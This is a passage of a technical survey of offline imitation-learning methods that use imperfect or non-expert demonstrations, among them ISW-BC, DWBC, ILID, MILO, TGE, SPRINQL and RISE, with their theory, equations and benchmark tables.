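In practice, a discriminator scores how typical each pair is of the safe demonstrations. The method sets the threshold so that it rejects fewer than 1% of the pairs in those demonstrations. It multiplies the weights of pairs above the threshold by $e^\lambda$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training to meet the constraint.

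The tests covered 38 simulated tasks, with ten fast trajectories, ten safe ones and a larger unlabelled dataset for each. DexDICE stayed within the safety limit in 31 tasks and had the highest reward among the safe methods in 19, including ties. A version of DemoDICE with a penalty for differing from the safe data was safe in 32 tasks but had the highest reward in only nine. This supports the claim that matching the safe expert's frequencies reduces performance. With only two safe trajectories, DexDICE could not reliably estimate which pairs were safe.

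Its designers also trained a wheeled robot on 114 drives by a human operator, ten labelled fast and ten cautious. The robot reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took about 17 seconds on average. BC trained on the cautious drives succeeded eight times and took 36 seconds. DemoDICE also succeeded eight times, in about 16 seconds, and spent 0.7% of its time too close to obstacles. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference between eight successes and ten.

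A theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, the ideal solution will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy that controls the robot, which is a Gaussian and so gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. Moving each proposed action to a nearby acceptable one reduces the problem, but some states may have no recorded acceptable action.

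### Borrowing from another robot

Extra data can also come from a different machine. Chu and colleagues consider a robot arm with one labelled expert trajectory and a small set of imperfect ones. They supplement these with 400 expert and 2,000 mixed trajectories from another model of arm. The two arms have different states and actions, so their recordings can't simply be pooled.

Their method, AdaptDICE, first trains DemoDICE on the well-recorded robot. It then learns to translate the new robot's states and actions into those of the old one. A good translation makes the old value function consistent with the new robot's rewards and transitions. Each sample from the new robot finally gets a blend of two weights,

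$$w=b\,w_{\text{old}}+(1-b)\,w_{\text{new}},$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ comes from the translated pair and $w_{\text{new}}$ from DemoDICE on the new robot's data. With $b=0$, the method is DemoDICE, which gives a direct test of the benefit of transfer.

| Task | DemoDICE on the new robot's data | AdaptDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,534 ± 200 | 2,290 ± 329 |
| Ant | 3,922 ± 247 | 3,673 ± 451 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 ± 2 | 4,171 ± 2,659 |
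| Lifting a block | 12 ± 13 | 39 ± 14 |
| Opening a door | 58 ± 7 | 140 ± 31 |
| Wiping a table | 14 ± 13 | 20 ± 19 |

Transfer helped most where DemoDICE had failed on its own, and did not help in Hopper and Ant, where DemoDICE already worked. More data from the new robot also made a large difference. In HalfCheetah, the score rose from 4,171 to 9,296 with five labelled trajectories instead of one, and to 10,106 with five times as many imperfect trajectories, of which 1% came from the expert.

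In theory, the blended weights are on average at least as accurate as the better of the two sources, provided that the better source is known. In practice it isn't, because the correct weights are unknown. AdaptDICE uses the current $w_{\text{new}}$ in their place, and estimates the error in the new robot's weights from how much they have changed since the previous update. Weights that have stopped changing at wrong values therefore get a low error estimate, and the method relies on them more.

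## Selecting and weighting imperfect data

DemoDICE and its successors learn a value function to weight each recorded sample. Simpler methods use a discriminator to weight or select samples directly, then train the policy by ordinary supervised learning. The discriminator must learn to recognise good behaviour from only a handful of expert demonstrations.

### The cost of pooling everything

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, worked out what happens if a learner skips this step and applies BC to all the data. Suppose each recorded run comes from the expert with probability $\eta$ and otherwise from a novice with policy $\pi^\beta$. With $N$ runs in total, the imitation gap is at most of order

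$$(1-\eta)\big(V(\pi^E)-V(\pi^\beta)\big)+\frac{|\mathcal S|H^2\log N}{N}.$$

More data shrink only the second term. If the expert produced 5% of the runs and earns 100 points per run, while the novice earns 40, the first term is $0.95\times 60=57$ points.

With unlimited data and a policy that can make a separate choice for every state and step, pooled BC takes each action as often as the pool does in the same state at the same step. It therefore also visits each state as often as the pool does and earns the pool's average reward, $0.05\times100+0.95\times40=43$, where 100 is the expert's reward and 40 is the novice's. This is exactly 57 points below the expert's reward, so the 57-point loss is more than a worst case.

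Pooling can still be the better option. The first term is zero if the novice is as good as the expert, and BC trained on very few expert runs alone may lose more than 57 points.

### From a classifier's output to a weight

Li and colleagues remove the first term with importance-sampling-weighted BC (ISW-BC), which has four steps:

1. Train a discriminator $c(s,a)$ to output 1 for expert samples and 0 for pooled samples. The pool includes the expert's samples, so these appear under both labels.
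2. Convert the output into a weight, $w=c/(1-c)$. A perfect discriminator outputs $d^E/(d^E+d^U)$, so the weight equals the density ratio $d^E/d^U$.
3. Drop every sample with a weight below a threshold $\delta$.
4. Fit the policy by BC on the remaining samples, multiplying each sample's loss by its weight.

When the expert supplies 5% of the pool, a state-action pair that only the expert visits has a weight of 20, one that both drivers visit equally often has a weight of 1, and one that only the novice visits has a weight of 0. With these weights, every pair counts as much as it does in the expert's own behaviour. DemoDICE's weights don't achieve this, because its penalty always pulls the solution towards the pool. Unlike ISW-BC's weights, however, they depend on where an action leads.

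With $N_E$ expert runs and $N_S$ novice runs, Li and colleagues prove that the gap of ISW-BC is at most of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|H^2}{N_E+N_S/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the expert visits one of its own state-action pairs more often than the novice does. With 10 expert runs, 1,000 novice runs and $\kappa=20$, the guarantee is as good as for 60 expert runs. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, it is as good as for 11. A single expert action that the novice never takes makes $\kappa$ infinite, and the extra data then add nothing to the guarantee.

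The theorem also assumes that some linear classifier can separate the expert-like samples in the extra data from the rest, that the trained discriminator comes close enough to it, and that the learner knows a threshold between the two groups. Li and colleagues set the threshold to zero in their experiments, so they keep every sample.

### A discriminator that memorises

Li and colleagues also prove that ISW-BC reduces to plain BC on the expert data, however many novice runs there are, if the discriminator treats every state-action pair separately, as a lookup table would. A good sample that appears only in the extra data then has a discriminator output of 0 and a weight of 0.

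The exact density ratio between the recorded datasets therefore gives no improvement over BC. The method improves on BC only if the discriminator generalises from the few expert samples and gives a positive weight to similar samples that it has seen only with label 0. In continuous tasks almost no pair occurs twice, so a large network could memorise a single expert trajectory and also fail to improve on BC.

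A small example in the paper shows how generalisation can succeed. It describes each of four samples by two numbers and trains a linear discriminator on them. The published solution implies these weights:

| Sample | Features | Labels in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2.70 |
| Expert | (−1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.36 |
| Good sample from the extra data | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.17 |
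| Bad sample from the extra data | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 0.61 |

The good sample points in the same direction as one of the expert's samples, so the two have nearly the same weight. A threshold of 1 would remove only the bad sample. Without a threshold, the bad sample counts about half as much as the good one.

The method depends on the discriminator having suitable features, but the theory gives no way to find them. For MuJoCo, Li and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output between similar samples. In Atari games, a discriminator with its own image network did worse than one that reused the policy's image features, perhaps because the separate network had fitted irrelevant parts of the background. One hidden layer worked best with clean extra data, and three with corrupted data. Li and colleagues have no explanation for this difference,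 and a strictly offline learner could not have used test runs to find the best number of layers.

### Finding hidden expert runs

In MuJoCo, each method received one labelled expert trajectory and one of three kinds of extra data. The "replay" data are about a million steps saved while the expert was learning, many of them close to expert level. The "noisy" data are ten expert runs plus five more with the recorded actions replaced by random ones, and the "mixed" data are ten expert runs plus ten random runs. The Atari tests used four times as much extra data as expert data, and in the noisy version a quarter of the extra data had random actions. Scores are averages over tasks, with 0 for random play and 100 for the expert.

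| Extra data | BC, expert data only | BC, pooled data | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, replay | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| MuJoCo, noisy | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| MuJoCo, mixed | 38 | 51 | 83 | 59 | 88 |
| Atari, replay | 32 | 50 | 48 | 7 | 50 |
| Atari, noisy | 32 | 27 | 31 | 16 | 36 |

ISW-BC scored best or tied for best in every row. As the theory predicts, pooled BC did well with replay data, where the novice is nearly an expert, and fell below expert-only BC when many actions were wrong.

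Like SMODICE's tests, the MuJoCo tests mostly measure how well a method finds expert runs hidden in the extra data, since those data always held at least ten times as much expert-level behaviour as the labelled trajectory. They don't show how well weighting works when the extra data contain no such runs. BC's score of 38 is also well below what BC with weight decay had earlier achieved with one complete trajectory.

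Li and colleagues also tested the weights on image classification, where each prediction is a single decision, so errors can't compound. The expert data were pictures in one style, such as paintings or sketches, and the extra data were pictures in five other styles. Average accuracy was 84.1% for BC on the expert style alone, 83.6% for pooled BC and 85.2% for ISW-BC. The weights helped here too, but the gain over BC on the expert style alone was only about one percentage point.

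### Training the policy and the discriminator together

Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), introduced in 2022, uses a discriminator that receives the state, the action and the probability that the current policy gives to that action. A policy that has already learned something from the expert gives expert-like actions a high probability, so this probability helps indicate a sample's quality. The discriminator's loss also allows for expert-quality samples in the extra data by subtracting the penalty they would cause if they made up a preset share of that data. The user has to guess this share.

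DWBC weights a sample from the extra data by $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the discriminator's output. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 10 and 1.1, a ratio of 9, while ISW-BC's weights are 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81. Since no extra sample can have a weight below 1, DWBC relies on a separate, adjustable weight on the expert's samples to outweigh the bad ones. Li and colleagues object that the discriminator's output no longer estimates a density ratio once the discriminator depends on the policy, so DWBC may not recover the expert even with unlimited data.

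Its results are uneven. It came second with noisy MuJoCo data, but scored 44 with replay data, where simple pooling scored 92. In Atari, it did worse than BC trained on the expert data alone.

### Judging an action by where it leads

When a novice driver steers back into the lane from the verge, the resulting state-action pairs are unlike any in the expert's recordings, so a discriminator that compares such pairs will tend to give them low scores. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu et al., 2024) points out that methods relying on such a discriminator discard the behaviour a policy most needs once it has strayed from the states the expert visited.

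A grid of four connected rooms illustrates the problem. The only expert demonstration starts from one square, and the test starts from another. Near the test's starting square, no recorded action looks like the expert's, so DWBC and ISW-BC have little to guide the policy onto the expert's route, even though the imperfect data contain moves that lead there.

Their method, ILID, finds these moves by looking at the states that follow them:

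1. A discriminator that sees only states marks the places in the imperfect runs that look like expert states.
2. From each marked state, the algorithm goes back up to $K$ steps and selects the state-action pairs that led there.
3. The policy trains on the pooled data with ISW-BC's weights and also on the selected pairs, but it uses a selected pair only if its own state does not look like one of the expert's.

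The restriction in the last step keeps novice data from spoiling the policy in states where the expert's action is known. For example, a novice may swerve inside the lane and still end up in another expert state, and without the restriction the policy could learn to copy the swerve. When Yue and colleagues removed the restriction, training became unstable and ineffective.

Memorisation is less of a problem for ILID than for ISW-BC. In a task with finitely many states, a state discriminator that has only memorised the expert states can still identify one when it appears in a novice trajectory, so ILID can select the steps before it. In continuous tasks, though, the discriminator also has to generalise from few expert states.

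Going back several steps can include detours in the selected data. If a novice on the road's verge drives away from the lane for five steps and then returns over the next five, setting $K=10$ selects all ten steps. Yue and colleagues varied $K$ from 1 to 100, and performance rose at first, then levelled off, so the recoveries evidently mattered more than the detours in their tasks.

Their theorem covers an idealised version with deterministic transitions. The extra data consist of $n_S$ single steps that lead from possible starting states to starting states in the $n_E$ expert runs. The gap is then at most

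$$\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{e\,(n_E+n_S)}+(\Delta+1)\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{e\,n_E}},$$

where $e\approx2.72$ and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states. With 20 states, runs of 1,000 steps, 10 expert runs, 10,000 extra steps and $\Delta=2$, the bound is about 3 points, while the corresponding bound for BC is 736. One good step replaces a whole run of guessing. However, the theorem takes the helpful steps as given and assumes that a single step is enough, so it says nothing about how well ILID finds them.

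In the experiments, every task had 1,000 imperfect trajectories and between 1 and 25 expert ones. ILID scored highest in all 21 tasks except Hopper.

| Task | Expert trajectories | BC, expert data only | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 16.7 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Ant | 1 | −15.6 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
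| Turning a pen | 10 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 75.1 |
| Hammer | 10 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Lifting an object, from images | 25 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

The extra data in the MuJoCo tasks came from random behaviour, as in OLLIE's tests, so the gains there can't come from expert runs hidden in that data. ILID scores close to OLLIE (63 against 57 in Ant, and 58 against 60 in Walker2d) without adversarial training, and runs about as fast as BC.

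ILID selects the steps in imperfect runs that lead to states like the expert's. If no imperfect run reaches such states, the method has nothing to select.

### Regularising the discriminator

If so much depends on how the discriminator generalises, it makes sense to regularise the discriminator as well as the policy. Yoon and Seo do this in RAIL, a method that trains a policy offline and then continues to update it during use. They first build a rough density model of each dataset, $p_E$ for the expert's and $p_S$ for the extra data. Each model multiplies a mixture of Gaussians for the states by a BC policy for the actions. A penalty then pulls the discriminator's output $c$ towards the ratio $q$ that these models imply:

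$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-q)^2\big],\qquad q=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_S}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then fades, because a rough estimate is most useful before the discriminator has learned much.

Yoon and Seo justify the penalty by the imbalance between the datasets. With 100 times as many extra samples as expert samples, a discriminator that counts all samples equally outputs 1/101 instead of 1/2 for a pair that is equally common in both datasets. This bias is largely harmless for weighted BC because it divides every weight $c/(1-c)$ by the same factor of 100, which doesn't change the best policy. It can do harm if the algorithm also limits the discriminator's output, as RAIL does by keeping it between 0.01 and 0.99, because many poor samples then get the same weight. The penalty more likely helps because the density models vary smoothly, so they give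 some credit to samples near the expert's recordings but not in them.

In an ablation without noise, adding the penalty to ISW-BC brought a modest but consistent gain:

| Task | ISW-BC | ISW-BC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

Yoon and Seo describe the expert data in this test as "10k expert demonstrations" without giving the unit. They probably mean 10,000 recorded steps, or about ten complete runs. Ten thousand complete runs would contain about ten million steps, far more than the extra data, whose size they give as one million. Ten runs is still a small dataset, but the ablation doesn't show whether the density models would be good enough to help if there were only one expert run.

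Another experiment varied the extra data while strong noise disturbed the states. The policy scored between 3 and 13 across the four tasks with only the best of four extra datasets, and between 39 and 62 with all four. Adding the last dataset, recorded from a random policy, raised the score from 34 to 50 in HalfCheetah and from 22 to 39 in Ant. The improvement from random data is surprising. The limits on the discriminator's output give every sample a weight of at least 0.01, so the policy imitates random actions where it has no better examples. If these actions average out to roughly zero, they may teach the robot not to react violently in unfamiliar states.

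### Critiques in words

A single weight can indicate how much to trust an action, but not what is wrong with it. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore attach a short text label to every recorded action. Hand-written rules generate the label from quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper. The label describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change.

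A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict these labels from the state and action, using both good and bad recordings. It stays fixed during policy training. In each expert state, the policy proposes an action, and the captioner estimates the probability of the expert's label given that action. Training minimises the BC loss plus a penalty that applies when the policy's actions make the expert's labels less probable than the expert's actions do. If a one-word label has a probability of 0.8 given the expert's action and 0.2 given the policy's, the penalty is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$.

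The imperfect data therefore affect the policy only through the captioner. Unlike ILID, the method trains the policy only in states from the expert's recordings, so it can't directly train the policy to recover from other states. It can only indicate which of the policy's errors in the expert's states matter.

Yang and colleagues prove that a small penalty implies a small imitation gap, under strong assumptions. The labels must distinguish any two actions whose difference affects the reward. A rule that assigns the same text to steering commands of 0.40 and 0.41 violates this if that difference changes the reward even slightly. The bound also contains a constant that measures how strongly later rewards depend on an action. This constant can grow exponentially with the horizon in an unstable system, so the theorem doesn't rule out compounding errors.

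The next table shows success rates in percent for five of their eight tasks. All the policies are simple feedforward networks.

| Task | BC, expert data only | DWBC | DemoDICE | ILID | BC with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping a block | 76 | 66 | 68 | 92 | 90 |
| Putting a lid on a box | 55 | 65 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| Pushing two blocks | 34 | 26 | 4 | 28 | 47 |
| Hammer | 96 | 88 | 97 | 90 | 99 |
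| Moving a ball | 71 | 48 | 65 | 81 | 71 |

ILID's lead is much smaller here than in its designers' tests, and in two of these tasks it did worse than BC. One likely reason is that BC often had enough expert data to work, so the imperfect data could add less. The critiques were more consistent and never did worse than BC in these tests. In the two-block task, however, the type of policy mattered far more than the critiques. A diffusion policy trained on expert data alone succeeded in 84% of attempts, and critiques raised that to 88%.

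The comparison also favours the critiques because the rules contain task knowledge that the other methods don't use. In the box task, replacing the text with plain categories for the same three parts gave 82% success, so the wording added nothing there. Reducing the labels to a single reward gave 64%. When the labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model from 2025, instead of from the rules, success fell to 55%, the same as with randomly shuffled labels. The movement advice from o4-mini matched the rules only 19% of the time. The labels have to be accurate to help, and a stronger model might write better ones.

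The labels can also be used to select data when nobody has marked which runs are the expert's. Yang and colleagues kept only sequences with ten actions in a row that the rules labelled good. In the box task, 87% of the selected samples came from the expert. Plain BC trained on this selection succeeded in 85% of attempts, and BC with critiques succeeded in 94%.

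## Learned dynamics and inferred rewards

Weighting and selection determine which recorded actions a policy should copy. The same recordings also show how the car responds to steering, so a learner can use them to build a simulator and train the policy there to return to the expert's states. Alternatively, it can score each recorded step by how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour, then use reinforcement learning to find actions that lead to high scores. Either way, the policy can learn a route back to the expert's states that no driver completed, by joining the start of one recording to the end of another.

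### Imitating inside a learned model

Chang, Uehara and colleagues, in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, build such a simulator. Their algorithm, MILO, needs a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from a weaker policy. It works in three steps:

1. Train several neural networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
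2. Define a penalty $b(s,a)$ for each state-action pair as the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions.
3. Run the policy inside the learned model and improve it until its simulated behaviour resembles the expert's, while keeping the penalty low.

MILO works with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Its objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^{\pi}}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D_E}\big[f(s,a)\big],$$

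where $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy inside the model and $\mathcal D_E$ is the expert data. The function $f$ is the cost that best separates the policy from the expert. The practical version computes this $f$ from a formula, so it has no second network to train, and it adds the ordinary BC loss on the expert pairs. Unlike the offline version of ValueDICE, MILO tests the policy in states that no expert recording contains.

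The penalty guards against model exploitation, in which a policy achieves low predicted costs by taking advantage of the model's errors. Suppose the model has seen only drives on asphalt and predicts that the car grips just as well on grass. A policy trained in this model may learn to cut corners across the grass. The networks usually agree where they have data and disagree elsewhere, so the penalty discourages such shortcuts. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty, training was less stable and MILO generally ended with a worse policy. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the penalty stays small despite the error.

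### What the extra data must cover

In the theory, $\sigma(s,a)$ limits how far the model's prediction for a pair can be from the truth, and the penalty is of order $H\sigma$. An error of $\sigma$ in the next state can distort the remaining cost by at most about $H\sigma$, so with this penalty no policy looks cheaper in the model than it really is. With $n_E$ independent expert pairs and a finite class $\mathcal F$ of candidate costs that contains the true one, the imitation gap is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, at most

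$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}.$$

The first term averages the model's error over only the expert's state-action pairs. It therefore shrinks as extra data are added under partial coverage, which requires the extra data to contain every pair the expert visits, at a frequency not too far below the expert's, but not to cover the rest of the state space. For continuous tasks, it is enough for the extra data to vary in every direction in which the expert's features vary, even if no pair appears in both datasets.

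A learner that knows where the expert's actions lead can stay among the states the expert visits, including those missing from the few demonstrations, as MIMIC-MD does. If the policy has already left those states, the learner's dynamics model must also be accurate outside them.

The bound requires few expert pairs but a very accurate model. For 100 steps, 100 expert pairs, about 550 candidate costs and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about 45 points out of 100. The first term falls below 100 only if the average $\sigma$ on the expert's pairs is below about 0.00125, which a neural network is unlikely to achieve in a complicated task. Chang and colleagues compare their bound with one for BC that grows as $H^2$, but Foster and colleagues' later analysis gives a BC bound that grows more slowly with the horizon when the expert is deterministic.

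### MILO with very few expert samples

The experiments used five MuJoCo tasks, with a million steps of extra data for each. Chang and colleagues chose expert samples small enough that BC performed poorly, such as 100 state-action pairs in Humanoid. MILO outperformed BC and ValueDICE in all five tasks. It came close to the expert in three, and in the other two, Walker2d and Humanoid, it reached the expert's level with one trajectory's worth of samples.

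Chang and colleagues drew these few samples at random from 100 expert trajectories, so 100 pairs could come from dozens of different runs. A single recording of 100 consecutive steps would be far less varied.

MILO's results depended heavily on the extra data. The next table shows its reward as a share of the expert's with each of three datasets. The "weaker" data came from a policy about half as good as the one that produced the standard data.

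| Task | Reward of the policy behind the standard data | MILO, standard data | MILO, weaker data | MILO, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With the weaker data, HalfCheetah went from near-expert performance to nothing, while Ant barely changed. The reward of the recorded policy is therefore only a rough guide to whether its data cover the expert's behaviour. OLLIE scored higher with random data in all four tasks the two studies share, but it had a complete expert trajectory.

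### Turning a demonstration into a reward

The other approach needs no simulator. It uses the expert demonstrations to infer a reward for each of a fixed set of recorded transitions, then applies offline reinforcement learning, which needs those rewards to find a good policy.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* does this by measuring distances. Its method, TGE, trains a diffusion model on 32-step segments of the extra data. The model learns to remove noise from a segment, and its first half, the encoder, turns each segment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Segments with similar movements tend to have similar embeddings. The encoder sees only the states, since the expert recording contains no actions. The reward for a state $s_t$ is

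$$r(s_t)=-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\big(1+\lVert z_t-z_k\rVert\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the segment that starts at $s_t$, and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the $m=10$ nearest expert embeddings. All embeddings have length one, so the distance between two of them is at most 2. The reward is 0 for a perfect match, about $-0.41$ at a distance of 0.5 and $-1.10$ at the maximum. A density ratio can be practically zero for everything far from the expert, whereas this reward still ranks a poor segment above a worse one.

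TGE then passes the scored data to an existing offline algorithm, usually ReBRAC. ReBRAC has its own form of pessimism, a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, which it applies in both policy training and value estimation. TGE makes the policy's penalty stronger where the reward is high, so the policy stays closest to the actions in expert-like segments. This adjustment makes a large difference in some tasks, such as opening a door with a simulated hand, where it raised the score from 58 to 101.

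Segment length also matters. Embeddings of single steps gave much worse policies, probably because one state doesn't show where a movement is going.

### Why more expert episodes can change so little

With a million steps from a mediocre policy as the extra data and no expert runs among them, TGE scored almost the same with one expert episode as with ten:

| Task | 1 expert episode | 3 expert episodes | 10 expert episodes | The expert |
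|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 111.3 |
| Walker2d | 84.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 106.9 |

The method uses the expert episodes only to infer the reward. They contain no actions, so a tenth episode gives the policy no new actions to learn. The policy learns actions and their consequences from the extra data, which stay the same when expert episodes are added. One expert episode defines the goal well enough, since a walking robot repeats much the same stride throughout a run. Even short clips with a quarter of the observations in one episode gave scores of 67.1 in Hopper and 82.8 in Walker2d.

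A flat curve doesn't mean that the method has solved the task. TGE levels off at 61% of the expert's score in Hopper and 79% in Walker2d, and more expert episodes of this kind are unlikely to raise that limit. A comparison with a uniform reward, which gives every recorded step the same score, shows how much the expert's episode contributes:

| Task | Mediocre data, uniform reward | Mediocre data, TGE reward | Random data with 30 expert runs, uniform reward | Random data with 30 expert runs, TGE reward |
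|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 60 | 68 | 35 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 43 | 48 | 2 | 90 |
| Walker2d | 76 | 85 | 68 | 105 |
| Ant | 93 | 124 | 38 | 111 |

With mediocre data, ReBRAC achieves most of its performance without any information about the expert, except in Ant. The expert's episode helps far more when good runs are mixed with random ones, because the algorithm can then use the reward to identify which runs to follow.

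### When the reward marks the wrong thing

The door task also shows how an inferred reward can mislead. With human recordings and 30 hidden expert runs as the extra data, TGE scored 101, close to the expert's 105. It scored only 11 when the human recordings were replaced with ones that included a cloned policy's behaviour, although a method based on occupancy matching scored 101 with the same data.

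One possible explanation is that the embeddings reflect the phase of the task more than its success. A hand that reaches for the handle and misses looks much like the expert's hand at the same moment, while a successful pull on the door looks different from a successful reach. A failed attempt can therefore earn a high reward, and reinforcement learning makes this error worse because it optimises for high rewards. Walking has no such stages, which may be why TGE did better on walking tasks.

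### Ranked data and inflated values

If the extra data come from people of known skill, the learner can use their ranking instead of distances. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, assume several datasets in order of quality, such as recordings of specialists, experienced general practitioners and newer ones. They first learn a reference reward $\bar r$ that gives better runs a higher total. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals of two runs, the model's probability that run $j$ is the better one is

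$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

For totals of 1 and 3, this is about 88%. Training maximises the probability of the known rankings and keeps rewards similar within each dataset.

SPRINQL then learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Any such function implies a reward,

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The algorithm looks for a $Q$ whose implied reward is higher on the recorded data than on the policy's own behaviour, with more weight on the better datasets. A penalty $\alpha(r_Q-\bar r)^2$ keeps the implied reward close to the reference. This stops the large, poor datasets from dominating the small expert one.

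Learning values offline can lead to overestimation, a problem that BC doesn't have. Suppose ten actions that nobody took in a certain state are all worth 50, and the network's estimates are off by about 5 in random directions. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 58 on average. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose value is overestimated, and the inflated value spreads to the states that lead there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the action and the result would correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it.

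SPRINQL counters overestimation with a term that lowers the estimated values of sampled actions. Hoang and colleagues prove that the total of these estimates is no higher with the term than without it. This does not guarantee that the estimates fall below the true values, because the estimates without the term may be much too high.

Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on five MuJoCo tasks, using 1,000 expert steps, 10,000 steps of medium quality and 25,000 poor ones. They made the imperfect data by adding noise to the expert's actions. SPRINQL scored 78 on average, compared with 32 for weighted BC, 21 for DWBC and 12 for DemoDICE. With only the expert data and one set of 25,000 steps, its average fell to 51. They attribute the drop to the missing ranking, but this test also had 10,000 fewer steps of extra data.

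SPRINQL's results clearly improved in the two MuJoCo tasks tested when the expert data increased from 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Its expert recordings include actions, and its extra data are far smaller than TGE's, so additional demonstrations have more to contribute. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the same fivefold increase, from 100 to 500 steps, made no difference. Shrinking the extra data worsened results and made training unstable in Ant. The method also needs someone to sort the recordings by quality beforehand.

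### Learning the dynamics as features

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Imitation Learning upon Arbitrary Demonstrations by Pre-Training Dynamics Representations*, use the extra data in a more limited way. They don't simulate anything or score the recordings. They look for two sets of features, $\phi$ and $\mu$, that together reproduce the transition probabilities:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s')\,p(s'),$$

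where $p$ is a fixed distribution over states. If this holds exactly, the expected value of the next state is a weighted sum of the features in $\phi(s,a)$, whatever the value function is. With 100 features, the learner has to find 100 weights for this part of the value function, which takes far less expert data than training a whole network. The features depend only on how the robot moves, so random behaviour can supply them as well as skilled behaviour.

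The method learns the features first, then runs ValueDICE with a value function built from them. The practical version also adds an ordinary neural network to the value function, so the saving is smaller than the theory suggests. With one expert trajectory, the method earned clearly more reward than ValueDICE in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. With three expert trajectories in Ant, it stayed stable, while BC and ValueDICE started well and then got worse. It also outperformed DemoDICE and DWBC when there were 40 mediocre trajectories for every expert one.

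In a test on a real four-legged robot, the features came from a simulator and the demonstrations came from 1,000 seconds of the robot walking under its built-in controller. The resulting policy walked at nearly the same height as the controller, 31.6 centimetres against 32.4. BC and ValueDICE failed to walk stably, but they were trained only on the real recordings, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of more data.

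Like offline ValueDICE, the method evaluates the policy only in recorded expert states. Better features may help the value function generalise, but they don't add the missing states, so the policy is never trained to return to expert states after leaving them.

### Teaching robots the way back

Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, directly train the robot to get back to the expert's states. Every expert step earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the robot can follow the expert indefinitely is worth 100. A state ten steps away is worth about 90, and one fifty steps away about 61. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the quickest recorded way back to the expert's states.

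This requires recorded runs that have states in common. If one run moves a block from the edge of the table to the middle and another moves it from the middle to the expert's starting area, the learner can join them, but with camera images two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. Huang and colleagues found that the value estimates still worked across small gaps between runs, but the policy didn't. Their offline algorithm samples several actions from a diffusion policy trained on all the data, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The diffusion policy had fitted the recordings so closely that it never produced the action needed to switch from one run to another.

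The RISE method widens the choice of actions in two ways. It penalises the size of the policy's weight matrices so that the policy proposes similar actions in similar states. It also copies actions between recorded states that are similar according to a pretrained vision model. The smoothness penalties described earlier aimed to keep the policy from reacting too sharply, whereas here smoothness increases the number of actions that can be selected using the value function.

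The table shows success rates in percent. In the first four rows, the extra data come from undirected "play", in which a person moves objects around, and the tests start from a wider area than the expert's runs did. In the other four rows, the extra data are poor or failed attempts.

| Task | Expert runs | Other runs | BC, expert data only | ILID | Offline RL without widening | RISE |
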